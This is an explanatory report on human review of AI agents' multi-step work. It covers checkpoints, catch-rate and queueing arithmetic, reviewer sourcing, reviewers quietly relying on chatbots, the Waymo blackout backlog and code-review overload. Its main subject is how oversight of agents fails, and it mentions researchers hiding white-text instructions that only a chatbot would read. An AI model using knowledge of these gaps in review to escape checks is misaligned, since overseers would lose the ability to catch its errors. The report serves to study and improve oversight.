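# Human review of AI agents' multi-step work: who supplies it and when it fails

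## What it means for a person to review an agent's work

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as browsing, editing files or sending messages, and chooses each action itself. Its core is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, gives the model its tools and permissions and returns the result of each action to it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the model from the harness because a model's authority to act doesn't depend on how well it reasons, so even a weak model can hold broad credentials. Developers build human review into the harness because that is the part that can make an agent wait for a person.

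Review here means that a person examines an agent's plan, action or result and has the power to accept, correct or reject it. It is a very common safeguard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on its platform, gives one reason to add review: "Human review catches errors AI might miss". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites cases in which operators found a machine's errors and others in which they relied on the machine too much. It argues that human oversight, a requirement popular with legislators, needs a clearer concept behind it.

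Suppose an office manager needs a packaging supplier. She tells an agent to go through forty suppliers' web pages, record each firm's name, location, minimum order and price per box in a spreadsheet, and email the spreadsheet to the head of purchasing. This is now an ordinary job for an agent. OpenAI advertises that its ChatGPT agent navigates websites, fills out forms and edits spreadsheets, usually within 5 to 30 minutes. As the agent works, the harness keeps a trace, which is a record of the agent's plan, its actions, what each tool returned, and the reasoning the model wrote down. For forty pages, the trace could easily run to hundreds of entries.

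In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve employees of a large technology firm a very similar job. The employees asked an agent to find every tuna appetizer on a recipe website and save the names and links to an alphabetized spreadsheet file. They used a research interface, described in *Magentic-UI* (2025), that lets a person supervise an agent as it browses. In five of the ten attempts that ran to the end, the person and the agent together got the wrong result. Usually the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible on the screen. A file with recipes missing looks much like a complete one, so engineers would call this a silent defect, an error that produces no visible failure.

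### Five points at which a person can check

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of every step as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, and recommends human decisions at defined points instead. The supplier job has five such points, and the office manager will make decisions at those rather than approve every click.

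The manager can start by reviewing the plan. In *Magentic-UI*, the agent lists its intended steps in plain language, and the user edits the list, asks for a new one or accepts it. Nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. If the manager only wants firms that deliver to Ireland and the plan has no such filter, she can add it in a few seconds, before the agent wastes any work. But she can't catch a misread price, because the agent hasn't opened a page yet. Zhu and Cai write that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level argument error, meaning a wrong value that the agent later passes to one of its tools.

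An approval prompt stops the agent until a person permits one proposed action. The main design problem is deciding which actions should trigger it. *Magentic-UI* always requires approval for uploading a file and never for scrolling. For ambiguous actions, such as clicking a button, a second language model decides whether to ask. Cloudflare offers developers a version that records the pending action in full, halts before the tool runs, and continues from the same place once someone approves. In the supplier job, the obvious place for a prompt is just before the email goes out. If the manager is still reading prompts by then, she can see that the agent has picked the wrong Murphy from the address book, but the prompt won't help her much with checking the forty rows in the attachment.

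Zhu and Cai call an exchange "notification rather than control" if the agent asks after it has done something irreversible. Permission for a whole task doesn't have to cover each action within it. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks for confirmation immediately before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the task.

A step check is a review of one stage of a task before the agent starts the next. Suppose the agent stops after ten pages, and the manager sees that it has been copying prices per hundred boxes into the column for price per box. She corrects the rule once, and the agent applies it to the other thirty pages. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar practice called batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. Step checks suit errors that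 repeat or that later stages build on. However, a check after page ten can't catch a later slip on page thirty-one, and the manager has to be available partway through the job.

The final check is a review of the finished result before anyone delivers or uses it. The manager can now see the whole list for the first time, so she can notice that it has 37 rows instead of 40 or that one firm appears twice. But she can't undo what the agent did along the way, such as submitting a quote request to a supplier. A wrong but plausible price is also hard to spot in a spreadsheet, so she has to open the supplier's page to find it. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to review the result and its source before relying on it. For forty suppliers, that means repeating much of the original work. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, four of the twelve participants concentrated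 on the final result rather than the trace, and another four looked further only when something in the output seemed off.

Lastly, someone can audit a sample of finished jobs after delivery. This is too late for the purchasing head who has already placed an order based on a bad price, though a quick audit might still allow a correction. The audit gives the firm an estimate of how often the agent goes wrong, which it can use to change the agent's instructions or decide where else to check. Auditors can also check the agent's summary of its work against the raw log of its actions, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the auditor spots faults. If 7% of delivered jobs are faulty and someone audits 50 of them, the sample will contain three or four faulty jobs on average. An auditor who misses 40% of faults will report about two, and the firm will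 believe its error rate is near 4%.

### Taking over and watching

A person can take part in an agent's work without reviewing any of it. *Introducing Operator*, OpenAI's January 2025 announcement of an early browsing agent, describes a takeover mode in which the user enters passwords and payment details herself. It lists asking for confirmation before placing an order or sending an email as a separate safeguard. When the office manager logs in to a supplier's trade portal for the agent, she does one step of the task herself without examining any of the agent's steps.

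The border is blurry in places, because correcting is part of reviewing. Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026), in *AgentClick*, built a review screen on which the user can rewrite a single paragraph of an agent's draft email before confirming that it may go out. That still counts as review: she has examined the draft and decided what to do with it. (The paper demonstrates the tool through worked examples and doesn't test whether users catch more errors with it.)

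A user can also watch an agent work live. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* mentions a "watch mode" that requires the user's supervision on certain sites, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* adds that the agent pauses when the user becomes inactive. The user has to be present, but as long as she stays active, the agent carries on whether or not she has judged any of its steps. In the review episode in *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), by contrast, the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. This suggests that a practical test for whether a review took place is whether there is a recorded decision by a particular person about a particular piece of work.

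Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, divide the user's role more finely, into five types: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A consultant answers open questions, such as what the manager wants from the spreadsheet's layout. An approver confirms or refuses a layout the agent has already picked. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Many agents run without an approver. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of specifications for agents that work in repeated cycles and found human approval in 36% of them, mostly where an action was destructive, financial or external, or touched a live system.

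### Counting what review catches

Escalation means sending a piece of work from the agent to a person, and the escalation rate is the share of an agent's actions or results that a person receives. Some rule has to govern this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple one:

escalate if *p* < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > *B*

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the agent will succeed, τ is a confidence threshold that the developer sets, and *B* is the most the agent may spend on its own.

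The escalation rate alone is a poor measure of how much faulty work reaches a person. In one experiment in *Magentic-UI*, the agent could ask for help from a simulated user, another language model with extra information about each task. The agent asked for help in 10% of tasks, and the simulated user had to supply the final answer in 18%. About 48% of tasks still ended in failure. Even if every task in those two groups failed, the agent gave its own wrong answer without asking for help in at least 20% of all tasks. These numbers are old, from GPT-4o agents in spring 2025, but the distinction between how much work is escalated and how much *faulty* work is escalated still holds.

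The catch rate is the share of faulty items sent to a reviewer that the reviewer identifies as faulty. A false alarm is correct work that a person or rule escalates or rejects as if it were faulty. Both measures are necessary because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) accounts for both by treating monitoring as a signal detection task, a framework from the psychology of perception for situations in which people must tell real signals from misleading ones. *ReplayRCA* (2026) also scores an AI supervisor on both, deducting marks when it lets an agent make a mistake and when it interferes with an agent that was going to succeed.

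The errors that remain after review follow from three quantities. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *q* the share of faulty work that reaches a reviewer, and *s* the share of *that* work which the reviewer catches and corrects. If every caught fault gets corrected, *s* is simply the catch rate. Review then repairs a share *e* × *q* × *s* of all tasks, which leaves:

errors delivered = *e* × (1 − *q* × *s*)

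Say the office manager's firm runs 1,000 jobs like hers and the agent gets 100 of them wrong, so *e* is 0.1. Reviewers receive 50 of the faulty jobs (*q* = 0.5) and catch and correct 30 (*s* = 0.6). The formula gives 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07, or 70 faulty jobs delivered out of 1,000. To get an escalation rate we also need to know how many correct jobs the reviewers receive. If a rule meant to pick out doubtful work sends them 150, the full picture is:

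| | Sent to a reviewer | Not sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty jobs | 50 (30 corrected, 20 passed) | 50 | 100 |
| Correct jobs | 150 | 750 | 900 |
| All jobs | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The escalation rate is 20%, the catch rate is 60%, and the 150 correct jobs are false alarms. Even with a perfect catch rate, the firm would deliver 50 faulty jobs, because nobody looked at them. If reviewers received every faulty job but still caught only 60%, it would deliver 40. To deliver only 10, the firm would need the product of *q* and *s* to reach 0.9, for example with both at about 95%.

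The formula assumes that reviewers never damage correct work. If they wrongly "fix" 6 of the 150 correct jobs they receive, the number of faulty jobs delivered rises from 70 to 76. The result also depends on what counts as one item. An agent that gets 1% of spreadsheet rows wrong, independently of each other, will produce at least one bad row in about a third of forty-row spreadsheets. Its error rate is therefore 1% if we count rows and about 33% if we count spreadsheets.

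### The argument in six premises

When the manager forwards the list with the words "a person reviewed it, so it can be relied on", she is making an argument, and it needs six premises:

1. A competent reviewer exists. Somebody, whether the manager, a colleague or a person hired through a service that sells review, knows enough about packaging to tell a sensible price from a silly one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says the role typically goes to experts in the subject or to people trained to detect AI failures.
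2. The reviewer is free in time. One of Cloudflare's code samples lets a request wait seven days for an answer, which is no use if purchasing needs the list this afternoon.
3. The reviewer receives the faulty work, and not just some other spreadsheets that happened to be fine.
4. The reviewer sees enough to find the fault. For a misread price, that means the supplier's page as well as the row.
5. The reviewer recognizes the fault, the first time and the five-hundredth.
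6. The reviewer can stop the work, and someone is answerable if a fault passes. For an agent in mid-task, Zhu and Cai think that stopping it takes the ability to reject or modify a plan, pause execution, revoke the agent's credentials and restore a safe state.

In the formula, *q* depends on whether a competent person exists, has the time and receives the faulty job. The value of *s* depends on whether that person sees enough, recognizes the fault and has the power to stop it. The formula has no term for answerability, which concerns who bears the consequences of the 70 faulty jobs that went out.

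The conditions must also all hold for the same piece of work. If each of the six conditions other than answerability holds nine times out of ten, independently of the others, review stops about 53 of every 100 faulty jobs, since 0.9 to the sixth power is about 0.53. Independence is a simplification, because a reviewer who is short of time will probably also open fewer of the suppliers' pages.

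## Who supplies the reviewers

The first of the six premises is that a competent reviewer exists. For her supplier list, the office manager can look in four places. She can check the list herself, ask a colleague, pass it to outside staff whom her firm keeps under contract for this kind of work, or hire an expert for this one job. Here is roughly how the four compare for an ordinary office task:

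| | Expertise | Knowledge of the task | Independence | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Whatever she happens to have | The best of the four | Low, since she wrote the instructions | Immediate, if she is at her desk | Her own time |
| A colleague | Good, if the firm employs a specialist | Knows the firm, has to learn the job | Moderate | Minutes to days | A colleague's time |
| Contracted staff | Trained on one kind of item | Written guidelines | Separate from the user, but the firm pays them | Depends on the contract | A fee per item or hour |
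| An expert on demand | The widest choice | Only what the brief contains | Separate from the firm | Usually hours | Often tens of dollars a job |

The user knows things nobody wrote down, for instance that purchasing fell out with one of the forty suppliers last year. But she also wrote the instructions, so if she forgot to tell the agent that the boxes must be food-safe, she will probably forget to check for it too. Independence matters because a reviewer is most useful if her blind spots differ from the ones that caused the fault. The user may also know little about packaging, which could be why she gave the job to an agent.

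A colleague can offer a second opinion and already knows the firm. George Lee of Goldman Sachs told Axios that the bank uses human "checkers", especially for sensitive workflows (*"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*). But colleagues have their own work to do and may be reluctant to reject something their boss wants soon.

Contracted staff review the same kind of item all day, so they learn its typical faults, but they work from guidelines and can easily let through a fault that the guidelines don't mention. An expert hired for a single job might have bought packaging for twenty years, but if the brief doesn't say that the client needs delivery to Ireland, she has no reason to object to a firm that delivers only in France.

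### Who does the checking now

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed 306 people who build them for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Their main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so each figure is based on fewer than 86 answers.

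Thirty-one people answered the question about how they evaluate their agents, and 23 of them (74%) ticked human checking, in which domain experts, operators or end users validate the outputs. The paper's abstract says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could tick several methods, so their answers don't show which one they depend on most. About half ticked a language model acting as judge, and 39% ticked both. With 31 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the 74% figure is about 59% to 90% from sampling error alone.

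The question covered development as well as live use. A team whose experts grade 200 test answers before launch and never look at an answer afterwards could truthfully report using human review. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of agents' finished work that a person sees.

The study's other well-known figure comes from a larger sample. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. By that standard, the office manager's forty web pages would be a very long run without intervention. But an intervention isn't necessarily a review, since a user who just types the next instruction may also count as intervening.

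From their interviews, Pan and colleagues describe nurses who work with an insurance-authorization agent and engineers who carry out the repairs an agent recommends. About half of the surveyed systems (52% of 67) mainly serve the firm's own employees. Some teams said they deliberately start with internal users because errors do less harm there and someone is around to oversee the agent. The reviewers in these examples are mostly people who would have handled the work anyway, so they belong with the users and colleagues in the table.

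Pan and colleagues found these respondents largely through their own professional networks and events for people who build agents. They advise against reading the numbers as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. I would put more weight on the pattern in the interviews than on either percentage.

### Inside a hybrid service

A hybrid service is a paid service in which software does most of a task and hired people check, correct or finish it. Toloka's *Tendem* (2025) describes one in some detail. Toloka is a Dutch company that recruits freelancers to produce and check data, and Tendem is its service for office work such as research, data collection and copywriting. If the office manager gave it her supplier job, the work would go through eight stages:

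1. **Request.** She describes the list she wants in plain language and attaches any files.
2. **Clarification.** Tendem's agent reads the files and asks questions, such as whether "minimum order" means boxes or pallets.
3. **Plan.** The agent splits the job into steps and puts the critical or risky ones under an expert's supervision. Toloka calls these gated steps.
4. **Matching.** The system picks an expert with suitable skills and estimates how long the job will take.
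5. **Joint execution.** The agent browses and fills in the spreadsheet. The expert steps in when the output needs adjusting, and takes over if the agent gets stuck.
6. **Checks during the work.** Software runs light checks on the agent's output and on the expert's edits, and updates the plan if necessary.
7. **Checks after the work.** Software compares the result with the manager's requirements and attachments, and sends uncertain cases to a human quality specialist.
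8. **Delivery or rework.** The manager gets the spreadsheet, or it goes back for repair if there are still material problems.

The expert reviews the agent's work at some of these stages, but in stage 5 she may also do much of the work herself. It therefore matters whether anyone else checks the result, and Toloka's descriptions differ on this. In the paper's workflow, the quality specialist sees only the cases that the software flags as uncertain. In Toloka's *Connect Human Experts to Claude & ChatGPT via MCP* (2026), a separate specialist reviews the output after the automated check, apparently for every task. On the product page, Toloka's *Human expertise on tap for your AI agent*, the sample job scores 94 out of 100 on an AI-powered check and is then sent out automatically.

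The reviewers' level of expertise is also unclear. The product page promises "Domain PhDs and senior practitioners, not generalists" and gives the example of a lawyer who spots the one clause that kills a deal. But the 2025 paper excludes regulated or expert-level advice and high-stakes decisions, and a version of Tendem's connector from early 2026 told agents to avoid tasks that need medical diagnosis, legal advice, PhD-level research or real-money investment advice. Toloka's June 2026 guide lists finance and law among more than 30 domains, so its coverage may have widened since then. The uncertainty matters little for a packaging list, but a firm that wants a contract checked has reason to ask who will read it.

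### How an agent calls an expert

The manager's own agent can hand the job to Tendem through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so she doesn't have to visit the website. MCP is an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024 to connect agents to outside tools. A service that supports it publishes a list of operations, and the agent can call any of them as it would call a web search.

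Toloka's *Tendem MCP server* lists eleven operations, which let an agent call on an expert as it would any other software tool. Suppose the manager types "use Tendem to check these prices". Her agent calls `create_task` with a written description of the job. Tendem takes up to ten minutes to work out a price, which the agent shows her in the chat. If she accepts, the agent calls `approve_task`, which charges her account, and an expert starts work. The agent can do other things in the meantime and check the status with `get_task`. When the expert has finished, usually within hours, the agent fetches the files with `get_task_result`.

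A fully automated system may have no manager in the chat to accept the price, so Toloka tells developers to add their own approval step before `approve_task`. Without that step, an agent could keep buying reviews until the balance ran out.

MCP already had a way to ask a person for information, called elicitation, which was added in the June 2025 revision of the standard. The tool pauses and sends the user's application a description of the information it needs. The application turns this into a form, the user fills it in, and the tool continues. Toloka's *Human-in-the-loop for AI agents* points out that the form always goes to whoever is using the application at that moment. That is the right person to approve an email, but an office manager asked whether a coating meets the rules for food packaging may know no more than the agent. Elicitation has no way to find a packaging engineer to answer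 instead.

Toloka sells an alternative to elicitation, so it has an interest in pointing out this limit, but the limit does follow from how elicitation works. A developer could get around it without Toloka by writing a tool that sends the question to a named colleague. Either way, someone has to know a suitable person, and the agent or the user has to realize that the question needs one.

### Tendem against freelancers and ChatGPT

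Toloka compared Tendem with freelancers hired through the marketplace Upwork and with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent on 94 tasks. It commissioned practitioners to write the tasks, based on categories common on freelance websites, such as collecting business contacts, researching markets and building dashboards. For each task, a human rater graded one result from each of the three sources without being told which source had produced it. A result was "good" if it was ready for the client, "mediocre" if it needed some edits, and "bad" if it needed substantial rework.

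| | Tendem | Upwork freelancers | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 74.5% | 53.2% | 40.4% |
| Mediocre | 16.0% | 25.5% | 19.1% |
| Bad | 8.5% | 21.3% | 36.2% |
| Declined the task | 1.1% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Median total time | 16.4 hours | 35.0 hours | about 0.1 hours |
| Median price | $32 | $50 | subscription |
| Mean price | $69 | $48 | subscription |

Tendem's median price per job was lower than the freelancers', but its mean was higher because a few jobs needed a lot of expert time. A firm that sent in all 94 jobs would therefore pay more for Tendem, about $6,500 compared with $4,500 for the freelancers. That is roughly $93 per good result from Tendem and $90 from the freelancers. On these figures, Tendem delivers more good results in less time, at about the same price for each.

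The prices also aren't directly comparable. Toloka calculated a task's price as the cost of human labor plus the cost of running the AI, and a customer would presumably pay a margin on top of that. Toloka accepted the freelancers' bids as they stood, so the $50 is closer to a market price.

A 21-point lead over the freelancers on 94 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance, but the design of the comparison is a bigger problem. Toloka tested its own product, on tasks it had commissioned, with raters from its own professional network. Hiding the names of the systems reduces the risk of bias, and Toloka has published the tasks and outputs so outsiders can regrade them. But only one rater scored each task, though many were spot-checked, so we don't know how often a second rater would have disagreed.

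Toloka also didn't hire the strongest freelancers. It preferred the cheapest candidate with a job-success score above 80%, or a promising newcomer, and took the lowest acceptable bid. A client who paid for an experienced specialist might have got much better work. Toloka didn't tell the freelancers whether they could use AI, so some of this "human-only" group may well have used ChatGPT. The comparison also used the 2025 version of ChatGPT Agent. Agents have improved a lot since then, which could have narrowed its gap with Tendem, although Tendem's own agent may have improved as well.

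Toloka never ran Tendem's agent on the 94 tasks without its human experts, which is the most serious gap in the evidence on what review adds. It tested the agent alone on public benchmarks, where it scored about the same as ChatGPT Agent (71.0% against 68.9% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research). This suggests that the experts account for a good part of Tendem's 34-point lead, but BrowseComp questions have short answers that a program can verify, while the 94 tasks required work such as spreadsheets and reports. Even if the experts did make the difference, they may have done the hard parts themselves rather than caught the agent's errors.

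One figure in the table bears directly on whether work can be relied on because a person reviewed it. Tendem delivered 93 results, and according to Toloka, each went through a quality review first. The rater found that 23 of them, about a quarter, still weren't ready for a client, and 8 of those needed substantial rework. That is a fairly high rate of leftover problems for a service sold on verification, but we can't calculate a catch rate from it because Toloka doesn't report how many faults its reviewers found and fixed.

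### Other services, and hidden workers

Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, sells TurboTax Live, where a customer can prepare a tax return in the software and have a tax expert review it before she files. The job is much narrower than Tendem's, so competent reviewers are easier to find, since every customer needs the same kind of expert.

Amazon designed its Augmented AI service for developers who want people to check a model's predictions. Developers could choose their own employees, staff from an outside vendor, or freelancers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The quality of the review could therefore vary widely between customers.

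Toloka, Intuit and Amazon all advertise their human reviewers, but some firms have allegedly hidden the people doing the work. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. He had told them that Nate's AI could complete purchases in online shops without human help. According to the indictment, the true automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in a call center in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

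If the charges are right, Nate's investors paid for software when people were doing the work. A client of a hybrid service runs the opposite risk of paying for a person's judgment and getting a chatbot's. She would find it hard to tell which she got, because she sees only the finished work.

### Reviewers who use AI themselves

A reviewer who pastes the supplier list into a chatbot and asks whether it is right provides a less independent check than the client thinks she is paying for. If the chatbot runs on the same model as the agent, or a similar one, it may well misread the same price in the same way.

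Researchers have mostly studied AI use among crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. A 2023 study estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to summarize texts, and in a later survey 34% of participants admitted to using them. In the newest measurement, *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people in July and August 2025 to fill in a short survey about drones and privacy, and recorded what each person typed, copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who copied the questions out and pasted outside text in, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using AI.

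Xu and Malkin flagged participants whose answers they suspected came from a language model. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Everyone in both groups had an approval rating above 98%, so a high rating did not keep flagged participants out. The Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect a few people with many accounts, since about 41% of those participants had closely related internet addresses. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm that the flagged answers came from a language model.

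Countermeasures against AI use had mixed results. When the researchers asked Prolific participants not to use AI, the number who showed signs of using it fell from four to none, a drop too small to prove much. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were now useless, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policies.

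Clients can't rely on spotting AI use afterwards either. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models, but the true number of affected studies could be much higher because some use may have gone unnoticed. Of the 44, 28 treated unusually fast work as a warning sign. But in Xu and Malkin's data, the suspected AI users were, if anything, slower, with a median time of about ten minutes against six for everyone else.

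A survey about drones is very different from checking an agent's work, and a vetted expert has more to lose than an anonymous crowd worker. There is less evidence on experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a research team hired annotators through a professional service to compare research plans written by AI, a task quite close to reviewing an agent's work. During the pilot, the team caught one annotator using a language model. It then added instructions to the guidelines in white text, which a person wouldn't see but a chatbot would read if an annotator pasted the document in.

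Academic peer review offers a larger sample of experts. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate that about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. The estimate comes from Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, and has not been peer reviewed. Even if the true figure is half that, expertise doesn't stop people from delegating their judgment.

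Toloka's terms of use for freelancers (2026) forbid "automated methods (including bots, scripts, or AI agents)" unless a task allows them, and let the company refuse payment for work that breaks the rule. It isn't clear whether the rule covers an expert who does the job herself but asks a chatbot for a second opinion. Under the terms, Toloka has no right to supervise how freelancers carry out their tasks, although it may record keystrokes and internet use on some tasks. The terms don't name Tendem in their list of Toloka's platforms, so Tendem's experts may work under different rules.

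Banning reviewers from using AI could also make some reviews worse. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) argues that a thorough human review of a single chatbot conversation can take extensive research and is often feasible only with AI assistance. If a reviewer has a chatbot find the relevant line on forty supplier pages and then reads each line herself, she may catch more errors than if she opened six pages and gave up. Her review becomes less reliable if she accepts the chatbot's verdict without reading the lines.

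None of these studies measured how much that lowers the catch rate. For example, the firm from the last section sends 50 faulty jobs to reviewers, who catch 60% of them. If 40% of the reviewers switch to passing on a chatbot's verdict, and the chatbot catches only 20% of the faults because it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, the overall catch rate falls to 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%. The reviewers then catch 22 faulty jobs instead of 30, and the firm delivers 78 faulty jobs instead of 70, while its records still show a human review for the same 200 jobs.

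## Whether a reviewer is free in time

A reviewer is available if a qualified person starts the review early enough to finish before anyone needs the result. The office manager's firm may employ an excellent packaging buyer, but he can't help her if purchasing wants the list by four o'clock and he is on a plane until six. Headcount doesn't measure availability, because ten qualified reviewers may all be asleep when a review is needed at three in the morning. A small office may need only one reviewer with a quiet afternoon. A hybrid service adds people to the pool, but one that usually needs hours, like Tendem, can't meet a deadline twenty minutes away.

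### Why waits grow so quickly near full load

Suppose the firm has four reviewers who each handle ten items an hour, so together they can handle 40. If agents send them 30 items an hour, the reviewers have a quarter of their time to spare, but items can still queue. Items arrive at uneven intervals, and one review may take a minute while the next takes fifteen. If six items arrive at once, at least two have to wait. The reviewers can't use the quiet spell beforehand to get ahead, because the agents haven't produced the work yet.

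Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the mean wait for this case:

mean wait in hours = *C* / (40 − λ)

Here λ is the number of items that arrive per hour, so 40 − λ is the team's spare capacity. *C* is the probability that a new item finds all four reviewers busy. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out a formula for it in 1917, for telephone exchanges. If *a* stands for λ/10, the formula for four reviewers is:

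*C* = *B* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2 + *a*³/6 + *B*), where *B* = (*a*⁴/24) × 4/(4 − *a*)

At 30 items an hour, *a* is 3, *B* is 13.5 and *C* is 13.5/26.5, or about 0.51. The mean wait is 0.51/10 of an hour, which is about three minutes. Here are the results for other arrival rates:

| Items per hour | Load | All four busy | Spare capacity per hour | Mean wait | Reviews that start within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
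| 20 | 50% | 17% | 20 items | 30 seconds | over 99% |
| 30 | 75% | 51% | 10 items | 3 minutes | 96% |
| 36 | 90% | 79% | 4 items | 12 minutes | 71% |
| 39 | 97.5% | 95% | 1 item | 57 minutes | 26% |

When the workload rises from 36 to 39 items an hour, it grows by 8% but the wait grows almost fivefold, mainly because spare capacity shrinks from four items an hour to one. A fifth reviewer would cut the wait at 39 items an hour from 57 minutes to about three. With only four reviewers, three quarters of the reviews will start too late if the agents need an answer within 15 minutes, though a manager who sees the reviewers busy 97.5% of the time may think the team is perfectly staffed.

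The table assumes that items arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, and that review times vary widely around their six-minute mean (an exponential distribution). It also assumes that any reviewer can take any item, and that reviewers work in order of arrival without breaks. The waits are long-run averages, so a team that starts every morning with an empty queue wouldn't reach the 57-minute average within one working day. A team that carries unreviewed items into the next day would gradually reach it.

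The assumption that any reviewer can take any item often fails in offices. A firm that insists on exactly the right expert for each job gets better reviewers but longer waits. If every item needs one particular specialist, the four reviewers have four separate queues, and one may sit idle while another has nine contracts on her desk. At 36 items an hour, split evenly between them, this raises the mean wait from 12 minutes to 54.

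Agents' work can also arrive all at once. If 40 agents run overnight and all their results arrive at nine in the morning, with nothing more for the rest of the eight-hour day, the average load is only 12.5%, but the mean wait is about 25 minutes and the last review starts after about 54. When requests exceed capacity for a while, the delay also continues after the surge ends. If 60 items arrive in one hour, the team will have about 20 left at the end of it. If arrivals then drop back to 30 an hour, clearing the backlog will take roughly two more hours.

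### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a surge like this on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a remote worker for a "confirmation check" first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and some cars stood in traffic waiting for an answer.

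The backlog took hours to build. At a city hearing in March 2026, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director said the cars coped well early in the blackout. By evening, they had met so many dark intersections that their requests increasingly overloaded the system. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says a stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

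KQED and SFCTA both write that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but The Voice of San Francisco traces that number to 1,593 stoppages listed in data that Waymo gave its state regulator. A company spokesperson told the newspaper that only a little over 800 cars entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. The explanation for the stoppages also comes from Waymo, which hasn't published the number of requests or the waiting times that outsiders would need to check it.

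Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that two months later about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That may be plenty on a normal day if cars rarely ask for help. But if 80 of the 800 cars had asked at the same moment, they would have outnumbered all the assistants on duty, who also had other cities to look after. It's hard to say how close to capacity the team usually is. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a senator's questions, including Waymo, disclosed how often their assistants step in.

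Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. After the blackout, it began giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively, and it told the city it had improved its staffing for major incidents. Both measures fit the queueing formula, since the first reduces the number of requests and the second increases the number of people answering them.

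As with the robotaxis in San Francisco, a single event can make many office agents unsure at the same time. If a popular supplier directory changes its layout overnight, every agent that reads it may ask for help the next morning, and a team that had plenty of slack on Monday could be hours behind on Tuesday. The harm in San Francisco tells us little about the harm from a late spreadsheet, because an office agent that waits for an answer doesn't block an ambulance. Stanford CIS, a research center on internet law and policy, also notes that some robotaxis were blocking each other, so the order in which assistants freed them mattered. Forty supplier lists in a queue don't usually hold each other up.

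### A software company that doubled its output

The Waymo backlog cleared once the company took its cars off the road, but a permanent rise in output is harder to deal with. Developers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which a colleague traditionally reviews before they are merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI coding tools to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

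By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI may not have caused all of this increase. The study's main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold gain from AI use. But reviewers had to handle the whole increase. Because more developers were active too, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

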